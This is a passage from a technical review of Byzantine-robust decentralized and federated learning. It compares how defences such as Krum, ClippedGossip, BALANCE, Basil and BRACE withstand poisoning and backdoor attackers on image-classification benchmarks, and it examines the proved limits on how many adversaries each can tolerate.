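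One of the tested networks has hubs. It is built by adding nodes one at a time, and each new node is more likely to link to nodes that already have many links. By the usual approximation for large networks of this kind, the best-connected fraction q of the nodes makes up about √q of every other node's neighbours, so the best-connected 25 per cent make up about half. The table lists this estimate beside the measured accuracy.

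| Byzantine nodes | Approximate share of an honest node's neighbours | Krum | Geometric median |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 95% | 97% |
| 30%, at random | 30% | 87% | similar to Krum |
| 60%, at random | 60% | 12% | similar to Krum |
| Best-connected 5% | 22% | 95% | 97% |
| Best-connected 15% | 39% | 89% | 89% |
| Best-connected 25% | 50% | 5% | 15% |

Random guessing would give 10 per cent accuracy. Training failed when Byzantine nodes made up about half or more of a typical neighbourhood, whether they were 60 per cent of all nodes or only 25 per cent. This supports counting adversaries around each node instead of across the whole network, although the estimate is rough for 128 nodes.

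The failures in this test are more informative than the successes, because random parameters look nothing like a trained model and a robust rule can easily reject them. Gaucher and colleagues warn that when a trimming rule removes every message from a crude attack, only ordinary training remains, and the rule looks better than it is. The 95 per cent accuracy with a few corrupted hubs therefore doesn't show that Krum would withstand a cleverer attack from the same hubs.

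Bhattacharya and colleagues also tested a small-world network, which is a ring of nearby links with some links moved to distant nodes. They made one end of every moved link Byzantine. With 27 per cent of nodes Byzantine, they report accuracy of 78 per cent for Krum and 80 per cent for the geometric median in one part of the paper, but more than 90 per cent in another. They conclude that small-world networks resist well-placed attackers better than networks with hubs do, but the conflicting figures leave this in doubt. The comparison is also weak because they raised the number of Byzantine nodes by moving more links, which changed the network too.

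Gabrielli and Tolomei have since compared attackers' positions more carefully. They placed five attackers among the 50 nodes of each of six networks with similar numbers of links, about four or five per node. All honest nodes used plain averaging, so the results show the effect of position without any defence. To find the "optimised" positions, they searched for the five nodes whose values carry the most weight among the honest nodes, directly or through relays, over the 30 rounds of training.

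The table gives averages over five runs on MNIST. The first three columns of results show how many percentage points of accuracy the honest nodes lost to an attack that pushes all models in one direction. The last three show how often a backdoor made an honest node's model give the attacker's chosen answer when an image carried a small mark. For the optimised positions, the table uses the better of two search methods.

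| Network | Loss: random | Loss: most links | Loss: optimised | Backdoor: random | Backdoor: most links | Backdoor: optimised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring of ten fully linked groups | 18.2 | 18.4 | 21.2 | 39% | 37% | 45% |
| Ten groups with more links between them | 19.8 | 19.9 | 20.9 | 41% | 39% | 45% |
| Hubs | 14.1 | 19.6 | 20.5 | 20% | 50% | 60% |
| Five loose communities | 16.1 | 20.6 | 21.3 | 27% | 56% | 65% |
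| Small core, large periphery | 13.1 | 19.3 | 20.8 | 17% | 50% | 61% |
| Links between nearby points | 15.2 | 15.3 | 20.8 | 32% | 29% | 50% |

Corrupting the nodes with the most links greatly helps the attackers when a few nodes have many more links than the rest. In the network with a small core, it roughly triples the success of the backdoor. In the two networks made of fully linked groups, all nodes have nearly the same number of links, so choosing the best-connected ones makes little difference. Where links join nearby points, the best-connected nodes may be close together and influence the same part of the network, an overlap that the optimised search avoids.

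Spreading the attackers out also works well only on some networks. An earlier method that does this caused a loss of 20.9 points in the ring of groups, almost as much as the optimised positions, but only 17.1 in the network with hubs. A designer who tests a defence against attackers at hubs could therefore still miss the most damaging positions. Some margins are uncertain because the backdoor results for the loose communities varied widely between runs. All the comparisons in the table use a Byzantine share of 10 per cent, so they cannot show how the effects of position and number combine.

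According to the survey by Gabrielli and Tolomei, researchers who tested robust rules in earlier work usually placed the attackers at random or chose their positions case by case. Most did not search for the positions where attackers would do the most damage.

### Attackers who push two groups apart

Gaucher and colleagues tested stronger attackers on a network with a mild bottleneck. The network has two groups of 13 honest nodes, and each node is linked to the other 12 in its group and to eight in the other group. Its μ2 is 16, compared with 26 if all 26 honest nodes were linked to each other. Each honest node also has between one and 11 Byzantine neighbours, depending on the test.

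The attackers know the network and use the split along which the honest nodes mix most slowly, which here separates the two groups. They push the nodes on either side apart, adjusting the strength of the attack on each honest node to maximize the error of that node's aggregation rule.

The proved conditions give very different limits for this network. For each condition, the table lists the largest whole number b of Byzantine neighbours per honest node that satisfies it.

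| Condition | Applies to | Largest b |
|---|---|---|
| 2b < μ2 | Limit for any guarantee based on b and μ2 | 7 |
| 4b < μ2 | Practical clipping rule | 3 |
| 8b < μ2 | Trimming, and ClippedGossip with the threshold used in its proof | 1 |
| 8b√26 ≤ μ2 | IOS | 0 |

In training on MNIST for 300 rounds, the attack that exploits the split damaged trimming, ClippedGossip and IOS more than two other attacks did. The practical clipping rule was highly resilient. Gaucher and colleagues conclude that their theory ranks the breakdown points of these methods correctly. Each learning test used one random seed. A separate test of averaging alone, with the two groups starting far apart, used six.

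These tests used ClippedGossip with its practical, unproved threshold, so its failure is not evidence against the proof. In another test, on CIFAR-10 with two groups of eight and a μ2 of 12, the description of the test lists one Byzantine neighbour per honest node in one place and three in another. The clipping rule's guarantee requires 4b to be below 12, where b is the number of Byzantine neighbours, so it covers one but not three. In the same test, raising the training loss did not always lower accuracy on new images, so a defence can look worse on one measure than on the other.

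The good result for clipping may also depend on the mild bottleneck. He and colleagues attacked ClippedGossip on a version of their network in which only a narrow connection joined two groups, with 11 honest nodes in total. The attackers tried to cancel the pull between honest neighbours. As the attackers' share of the weight around an honest node rose towards one half, accuracy fell considerably. At the largest shares, the average of all honest models did worse than the averages within each group, which indicates that the groups had again learned incompatible models.

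He and colleagues also measured the effect of the network without any learning. They placed four honest nodes in a line, two holding 0 and two holding 200, and attached an attacker to each of the two middle nodes. The median and the trimmed mean left a large error even when the attackers had little weight and the honest nodes were relatively well connected. ClippedGossip's error rose almost in proportion to the Byzantine weight divided by the square of the spectral gap, which fits the condition He and colleagues had proved for it.

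### Rings that trained beyond their guarantees

The ring has the strictest proved limits, but few experiments use one. An experiment by He and colleagues used a ring of five honest nodes with the same kind of data, each attached to two Byzantine nodes, so two thirds of the 15 nodes were Byzantine. Each honest node still combined three honest models, including its own, with only two Byzantine ones. The trimmed mean and the geometric median sometimes withstood the attack.

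Attaching an eleventh Byzantine node to one of the five then made the numbers equal at that node. Both rules failed every time, and the damage spread to the whole ring. ClippedGossip trained successfully in both cases.

ClippedGossip succeeded far outside the proved conditions. An honest ring of five has a μ2 of about 1.38, while 2b is 6 at the node with three Byzantine neighbours. But the honest nodes all had the same kind of data, so each could have learned the task alone, and the defence only had to limit the damage. With a clipping length of 0.1 and weights that add up to 1, a node's neighbours can move its model by no more than 0.1 in total per round, however many of them are Byzantine. The theorem covers a harder task, in which the honest nodes must get closer to the average of their starting values.

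A second test by He and colleagues did use different data. Ten honest nodes formed a ring in which each link had a 15 per cent chance of being moved elsewhere, and two attackers joined at random nodes. Wherever the links end up, μ2 among the honest nodes is below 1.2, while 2b is at least 2. ClippedGossip still performed well under all four attacks tested, and the geometric median came second. The attacks came from research on training with a server and were not designed to exploit the shape of a network, which probably made them easier to resist.

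Attackers' positions also matter on a ring. With plain averaging, Gabrielli and Tolomei found that a single attacker's backdoor survived for only some steps along the ring. With BALANCE, a rule that rejects models that differ too much from a node's own, moving four attackers to better positions on a 20-node ring raised the backdoor's success rate from 16 to 82 per cent.

The largest ring in these tests has 100 nodes, 33 of them Byzantine and placed at random. *FedSharp* (Sinha, Farajzadeh and colleagues, 2026) reports an accuracy of 93.5 to 94.9 per cent on MNIST and 32.8 to 48.8 per cent on CIFAR-10 for this ring. Every node receives models from the 66 nodes before it, so the ring is far from sparse.

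The nodes train one after another. Each first rejects models in which a single parameter is unusually far from the median, then tests the rest on its own data and averages the 33 with the lowest loss. Local trimming with f = 33 would need 67 incoming links per node, but each node here has 66. In the worst arrangement, half of a node's inputs could be Byzantine, but when Byzantine nodes are placed at random, the average is one third. The loss test also gives each node evidence from its own data, which a majority-based rule lacks.

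Sinha and colleagues compare their method with Basil, in which each node keeps only the models of its ten predecessors and continues from the one with the lowest loss. Basil reached only 29.4 to 38.1 per cent accuracy on MNIST, mainly because the simulated radio links added noise to every model. It did about as poorly when all nodes were honest. In a reference run without the noise, its accuracy against attackers who sent random parameters was close to that of *FedSharp*.

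That reference run is the better evidence about sparse rings, although it is a single run against a weak attack. With 33 attackers placed at random among 100 nodes, about one node in five has at least five Byzantine nodes among its ten predecessors, so it lacks the honest majority that a majority-based rule needs. Basil needs only one good model among the ten, which a node can usually recognise by testing the models on its own data.

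## What it takes to tolerate more adversaries

A node that uses Basil tests models on its own data, so the limits of majority-based rules do not apply to it. Other methods get around a limit by changing the network, making senders answerable for their messages, or accepting a weaker goal. Each has a requirement that a median or trimmed mean does not, and this requirement is often easy to overlook.

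### Trusted examples at the server

The proof of the one-half limit relies on the server receiving the same messages whichever half is honest. A few examples that the server knows to be genuine break this tie. In *Zeno* (2019), Xie, Koyejo and Gupta have the server try out each update u on such examples and give it the score

loss(θ) − loss(θ − γu) − c · ‖u‖²

where γ is the learning rate and c is a small constant that penalises large updates. The server then averages the updates with the highest scores. An update's score does not depend on how many others agree with it, so Zeno needs only one honest participant.

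Suppose five of seven participants are Byzantine. The honest loss is ½θ² and the model is at θ = 1.03. The server has a few slightly unrepresentative examples, which give the loss ½(θ − 0.05)². With a learning rate of 0.1, an honest update of 1.0 lowers the server's loss from 0.48 to 0.39. An update of 100 raises it to about 41, so the server can reject that update even if all five Byzantine participants send it.

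Later in training, the flaw in the server's examples starts to matter. Updates that move the model to 0.05 all pass the test, and any move away from 0.05 then raises the server's loss. Attackers in the majority can therefore hold the model at 0.05, although the honest optimum is 0. The server could have reached 0.05 by training only on its own examples.

The usual reply is that rejecting bad updates takes far fewer examples than training a good model. In *FLTrust* (2021), Cao, Fang and colleagues report that fewer than 100 trusted examples preserved accuracy when 40 to 60 per cent of participants were malicious and adapted their attack to the defence. The server computes its own update from these examples and discards any participant's update that points more than 90 degrees away from it. It rescales the rest to the length of its own update and gives more weight to those closer to it in direction.

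Testing updates on a server's data still requires someone to collect examples that resemble the honest participants' data. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning via Remove-then-Clip Aggregation* (Yang and Ghaderi, 2024) adds that this testing does not stop time-coupled attacks, in which small errors add up over many rounds. The validator in the *Covenant-72B* training run also supplies outside evidence of this kind, and the other participants have to trust the validator.

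### A node's own model as the reference

Without a server, an honest node can still trust its own model. Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Federated Learning*, use this in a method called BALANCE. In round t of T, each node i

1. trains its model on its own data, which gives w_i,
2. exchanges models with its neighbours,
3. accepts a neighbour's model w_j only if ‖w_i − w_j‖ ≤ r · e^(−t/T) · ‖w_i‖, and
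4. averages the accepted models and moves its own model halfway towards that average.

With the default tolerance r of 0.3, a node accepts models that differ from its own by up to 30 per cent of its own model's length at the start of training and up to 11 per cent at the end. This limit shrinks because honest models should move closer together as they train.

In the running example, suppose the node that holds 1.0 receives the other six numbers at the start of training. It accepts 0.8, 0.95, 1.1 and 1.3, rejects both 100s, and moves to 1.02. If the two attackers send 1.3 instead of 100, it moves to 1.06. Even a hundred attackers sending 1.3 could not push it above 1.15 in one round. The node's own tolerance limits the damage, so it does not need a count of its Byzantine neighbours.

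Fang and colleagues prove a bound on the final error that doesn't contain the Byzantine share at all. For strongly convex losses and after long training, the loss exceeds its minimum by at most a noise term plus

2r(1 − α) · MD / (μγ)

where α is the weight a node gives its own model (½ by default), M and D are upper limits on the lengths of the honest models and gradients, μ is the lowest curvature of the loss, and γ is the learning rate.

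This guarantee is much weaker than it looks. The bound is smallest when the node ignores its neighbours (α = 1). The theorem assumes that all honest nodes draw their data from one distribution, so a node that can keep drawing fresh examples can learn without the others. The bound is also uninformative at the default settings. If the best model's norm is at most M, convexity alone keeps the excess loss below 2MD. The theorem improves on this only when μγ is above r(1 − α), which is 0.15 at those settings. In the paper's regression test, γ was 0.0006 and the curvature μ was 1 or 2, depending on how one scales the loss, so μγ was at most 0.0012.

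The evidence for BALANCE therefore comes from its experiments. In the main experiment, 20 clients, four of them malicious, trained on MNIST, and each had ten neighbours. About 80 per cent of a client's images came from a single class. The table gives the highest error rate among the honest clients, averaged over ten runs, and also includes results for a ring of 20 clients. In the trim attack, malicious clients try to shift the aggregate as far as possible. The adaptive attackers know the honest models and the aggregation rule, and make small changes to honest models.

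| Rule | Ten neighbours: no attack | Trim | Adaptive | Ring: no attack | Trim | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 10% | 91% | 90% | 10% | 91% | 90% |
| Krum | 10% | 15% | 14% | 17% | 90% | 90% |
| Trimmed mean | 11% | 81% | 87% | 19% | 90% | 90% |
| Median | 14% | 63% | 66% | 10% | 90% | 90% |
| FLTrust, with each node's own model as reference | 10% | 88% | 10% | 11% | 90% | 11% |
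| BALANCE | 10% | 11% | 11% | 10% | 10% | 12% |

Among clients that trained alone, the worst had an error rate of 29 per cent, so training together brought a gain, and BALANCE kept nearly all of it. Fang and colleagues also raised the share of malicious clients step by step to 80 per cent. BALANCE was the only method they tested that withstood a malicious share of 50 per cent, and it withstood the adaptive attack even at 80 per cent, when only four of the 20 clients were honest.

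The ring result depends on where the attackers are. In this test, a backdoor succeeded against BALANCE in 1 per cent of cases, compared with the 82 per cent that Gabrielli and Tolomei reached with better-placed attackers.

### When a node's own data mislead it

A node that compares its neighbours' models with its own must accept differences as large as those between honest models, so attackers can deviate by the same amount without being rejected. A node with little data needs its neighbours' help most, but its own model is a poor reference. If a node's data are unusual, it may reject honest neighbours.

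BALANCE can cut honest nodes off from each other even when nobody attacks. In the earlier ring of six, whose two halves have different data, the first step takes the halves to 0.45 and 0.55, which are close enough for every node to accept its neighbours' values. In the second round, the nodes in the lower half reject the values from the upper half, because a smaller model has a smaller tolerance. In the third round, the upper half also rejects the lower half's values. The halves then train separately, as they do with the median of three.

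Neural networks that start from the same parameters may stay close enough to avoid this. When Fang and colleagues gave each client images from only three classes, BALANCE's worst error rate under attack was 14 per cent, compared with 10 per cent without an attack. FLTrust handled the uneven data less well, with an error rate of 88 per cent under the trim attack. Fang and colleagues attribute this to its assumption that the reference data resemble all clients' data combined. A client with unusual data then mistakes many honest neighbours for attackers.

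Limits that depend on the network can remain even when each node trusts its own model. In Yang and Ghaderi's method, each node also compares its neighbours' models with its own, discards the most distant ones up to a chosen total weight, and clips the remaining differences. Their theorem covers honest nodes with different data, which have to learn from one another to find the common optimum. Like the guarantee for ClippedGossip, it requires the Byzantine weight around each node to stay below a constant times the square of the spectral gap. BALANCE's bound avoids such a condition only because it assumes that honest nodes' data are alike.

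Yang and Ghaderi's method also needs an upper limit on the Byzantine weight. If nobody knows one, they suggest starting with a low guess and raising it until the accuracy is good enough. A node can measure accuracy only on data it trusts, so this approach again requires trusted data.

### Eight malicious clients out of ten

DFL-Dual, a method by Sun, Liu and colleagues, in *Byzantine-robust Decentralized Federated Learning via Dual-domain Clustering and Trust Bootstrapping*, combines a node's own model with guesses about the data behind its neighbours' models. A node

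1. reconstructs a small artificial dataset for each model it receives, by adjusting made-up images until they would produce roughly the same update,
2. measures how far apart every two clients are, both in their models and in these artificial datasets,
3. splits the other clients into two groups by their distance from a given client, keeps the group whose models point in a direction more like its own, and uses the distances to that group to calculate how much the given client diverges,
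4. repeats this for every client, splits them all into two groups by divergence, and averages the models in the group more like its own.

*Supplementary Material for CVPR'2024 Paper* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports the hardest test. Eight of ten clients were malicious, and the two honest ones were linked to each other but otherwise had only malicious neighbours. DFL-Dual reached about 96 per cent accuracy on MNIST under all six attacks, slightly above the 95.4 per cent that plain averaging reached with ten honest clients in the main test. On CIFAR-10 it reached 44 to 46 per cent, compared with 50 per cent without attackers. FLTrust, using each node's own data as the reference, reached only 10 to 16 per cent on MNIST under the three attacks meant to degrade overall accuracy.

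Each part of the method mattered in a test with 60 per cent malicious clients. Without the artificial datasets, the success rate of a backdoor planted with the "a little is enough" attack rose from under 1 per cent to 96 per cent on MNIST. Without the comparison with the node's own model, a different backdoor attack succeeded 95 per cent of the time. Sun and colleagues report that the defence still worked on CIFAR-10 against attackers who knew the honest models and the three distance measures.

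No theorem explains why DFL-Dual should work at 80 per cent. An honest client in that test could gain at most one honest partner, and it is unclear how much that partner helped because the results don't include the accuracy of a client that trained alone. Reconstructing data from other people's models may also breach privacy. Sun and colleagues say their artificial images reveal almost nothing about the originals, but they support this with sample images rather than a proof.

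### More links, arranged at random

If nodes have no outside evidence, better links between them can still raise the number of adversaries they tolerate. The arrangement of the links matters as much as their number. Suppose 1,000 honest nodes form a circle and each links to the six nearest nodes on either side. The algebraic connectivity μ2 is then about 0.004. If each node instead links to 12 random others, μ2 is about 5.4. A large random network with d links per node has a μ2 close to d − 2√(d − 1).

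The table applies the conditions of Gaucher and colleagues to such networks. The last column gives the share of an honest node's neighbours that may be Byzantine under the clipping rule.

| Honest neighbours per node | μ2 | Largest b with 2b < μ2 | Largest b with 4b < μ2 (clipping) | Byzantine share with clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 5.4 | 2 | 1 | 8% |
| 20 | 11.3 | 5 | 2 | 9% |
| 40 | 27.5 | 13 | 6 | 13% |

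With more links, the last column approaches the one fifth that clipping tolerates in a complete network. Each extra link requires sending and receiving one more model per round, and physical links, such as those between nearby radios, may be impossible to rearrange. Random links don't help much if attackers can see the network before choosing which nodes to corrupt.

If nodes draw new random partners in every round, as in the method of El Mrini and colleagues, no node stays surrounded by Byzantine nodes for long, so tolerance again depends on the Byzantine share of the whole network. The number of partners each node needs grows slowly with network size. Suppose 20 per cent of 1,000 nodes are Byzantine and training takes 1,000 rounds, which gives about a million random neighbourhoods. With 83 partners per node, the chance that Byzantine nodes ever make up half or more of any neighbourhood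 is below 1 per cent. For 100,000 nodes, 104 partners are enough.

A node has to request models instead of accepting whatever arrives, or the attackers could send theirs to everyone in every round. Someone must also control who joins, because an attacker who can register thousands of false nodes raises the Byzantine share, and choosing nodes at random then offers no protection. Even with perfect mixing, the limits for a trusted server still apply, because a random sample of a network with a Byzantine majority usually has a Byzantine majority too.

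### A ring with several predecessors

*Basil* (Elkordy, Prakash and Avestimehr, 2021) lets the designer choose S, the number of predecessors from which each node receives models. The nodes take turns, and each one trains the best of these S models further and sends the result to the next S nodes.

To be certain of having an honest model to choose from, a node needs

S ≥ f + 1

because f Byzantine nodes cannot fill f + 1 places. On a plain ring with messages in one direction, S is 1, and a single Byzantine node leaves its successor with nothing but a false model. With S = 3, a ring of 100 survives two Byzantine nodes wherever they are, whereas two non-adjacent ones cut the plain ring. For f = 33, Basil needs 34 predecessors, while local trimming needs at least 67 incoming links.

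If the attackers' positions are random, far fewer predecessors will do. Basil runs out of honest models only where S Byzantine nodes come in a row. With 33 Byzantine nodes among 100 and S = 10, the probability of such a run anywhere on the ring is at most

100 · (33 · 32 · … · 24) / (100 · 99 · … · 91) ≈ 0.0005.

Taking turns is slow, since 100 nodes need 100 turns to complete one round. The choice of model also depends on each node's own data. If a node holds only images of the digit 7, an attacker can send it a model that answers 7 to every image, and this model will have an almost perfect loss on that node's data. Elkordy and colleagues prove convergence only for honest nodes whose data come from one distribution. For uneven data, they have the nodes first share a small part of their data anonymously. Sharing 5 per cent was enough in their tests, but this works only if participants are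 willing to reveal some of their data.

### A ring that trusts its relays

BRACE, a method presented by Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning over Ring-All-Reduce Distributed Computing*, appears to tolerate 40 per cent malicious clients on a plain ring. Each client reduces every coordinate of its gradient to a vote of +1 or −1 and adds its votes to running totals that travel round the ring. The aggregate value of a coordinate is +1 if its final total exceeds a threshold and −1 otherwise. The results then go round the ring once more.

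In tests with 20 malicious clients out of 100, BRACE's error rate on Fashion-MNIST (small images of clothing) was 19 per cent under all eight attacks, the same as without an attack. BRACE tolerated up to 40 per cent malicious clients and failed at 45 per cent. The threshold was 5, so a coordinate needed at least 53 positive votes. With 20 attackers voting against it, 53 of the 80 honest clients had to agree, but with 45 attackers, 53 of the 55 honest clients had to.

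This does not contradict the limits for rings, because Fang and colleagues assume that attackers falsify only their own gradients and pass on the totals faithfully. They suggest enforcing this with a separate system that checks the clients' software. Without that system, one client could defeat the vote. For example, the 99th client to handle a running total could replace the 98 votes before it with 98 of its own choice. BRACE therefore tolerates as many attackers as a majority vote with a trusted counter, and the ring only makes the counting more efficient.

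### Signed messages and proof of misconduct

Nodes can use signatures to deal with dishonest relays, provided that an honest route connects every two honest nodes. With signed forwarding, even the two groups of 50 nodes that freeze under local trimming can aggregate as a trusted server would, so their limit on adversaries becomes one half, or less when honest nodes' data differ.

The extra communication is greatest on the sparsest networks. In a ring of 100 nodes, each node has to receive 99 models per round instead of two. For a model with a million parameters of four bytes each, this is 396 megabytes instead of eight. If a Byzantine node stays silent, a model may also have to travel the other way around the ring, through up to 98 links.

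Gillespie's July 2026 proposal suits such networks better than schemes that need votes, because nodes can merge their collections of signed vectors and proofs of equivocation in any order and over any route. If a node receives a proof after it has computed a result, it recomputes the result without the sender that equivocated. In a real training run, this might also mean repeating later steps.

Proofs do not help when the honest nodes are cut off from each other. In one of Gillespie's tests, three disconnected groups of nodes computed three different results, and all ten nodes reached the same result once reconnected. Two Byzantine nodes can cut a ring by staying silent, and their silence leaves no evidence that anyone could circulate.

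A proof also cannot deal with a harmful vector that its sender signs once and sends to everyone. Gillespie limits that damage with Multi-Krum, or with Bulyan if attackers might put all of their error into one coordinate, though Bulyan needs more vectors. An earlier version of the scheme saved work by comparing only 64 coordinates, which it chose by applying a formula to the submitted vectors. An attacker who submitted last could have predicted the choice and tried different vectors until the errors fell on coordinates that would not be compared. Gillespie therefore went back to comparing all coordinates, and in 900 attempts the scheme never selected an attacker's vector of this kind.

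Evidence of equivocation also does nothing for a ring that freezes although every node is honest, because there is nobody to exclude.

### A short list instead of one answer

When most inputs are false, an algorithm can still produce a few candidate answers and guarantee that one of them is good. Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2017) call this list-decodable learning in *Learning from Untrusted Data*. Suppose nine participants send numbers and only three are honest. Three numbers are close to 0, three to 50 and three to 100. Any of the three groups could be the honest one, so no single answer is safe, but the list 0, 50, 100 must contain a good one.

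If a share α of the inputs is honest, attackers can imitate the honest group about 1/α − 1 times, so the list needs roughly 1/α entries, or about five when 20 per cent of the inputs are honest. Charikar and colleagues prove that short lists are possible for a broad class of convex learning problems, as long as the honest data are not too spread out. The error of the best candidate on the list grows as α falls.

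Listing candidates in every round of training would be impractical, because three per round would produce 59,049 possible models after ten rounds. Charikar and colleagues avoid this by working with each participant's whole loss function, so their list contains finished models.

Someone still has to choose a model from the list. Charikar and colleagues also study using a small set of trusted data to make this choice, and choosing among five models takes much less data than training one. Without trusted data, the method can tolerate more than half of the participants being adversaries only if a list is an acceptable answer. Without a server, each node could choose using its own data, but a node that has seen only 7s might choose badly. The theory also doesn't cover neural networks, whose losses are not convex.

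### Redundant data

Gupta and Vaidya (2020) show in *Fault-Tolerance in Distributed Optimization* that a server can find the exact honest optimum despite up to f Byzantine participants out of n if and only if the honest data have a property called 2f-redundancy. This means that any group of n − 2f honest participants has the same best parameters as any larger honest group that contains it.

With seven participants and f = 2, any three honest participants must have the same optimum as all five. This holds, for example, if every honest participant's data follow y = 2x exactly and include at least one point where x is not zero, because each participant's data alone then give the slope 2. It fails in the three-group example used to prove the 1/(2 + B²) limit, where the three participants with nearly flat losses have a very different optimum from all five honest participants.

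Redundancy thus removes the error that heterogeneity would otherwise cause, but it does not raise the limit above one half, because a group of n − 2f would have no participants if f were n/2. Noisy data almost never satisfies redundancy exactly, so Liu, Gupta and Vaidya relaxed the condition in 2021. They showed that if the optima of these groups differ by at most ε, a server can get within 2ε of the honest optimum.

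The owner of a data centre can create redundancy by giving the same examples to many machines. If each example goes to 2f + 1 machines, at least one copy survives the loss of any 2f of them, but for f = 10 this means storing and processing each example 21 times. Hospitals or phone users who train together because they cannot share their data do not have this option and must rely on whatever redundancy their data already have.
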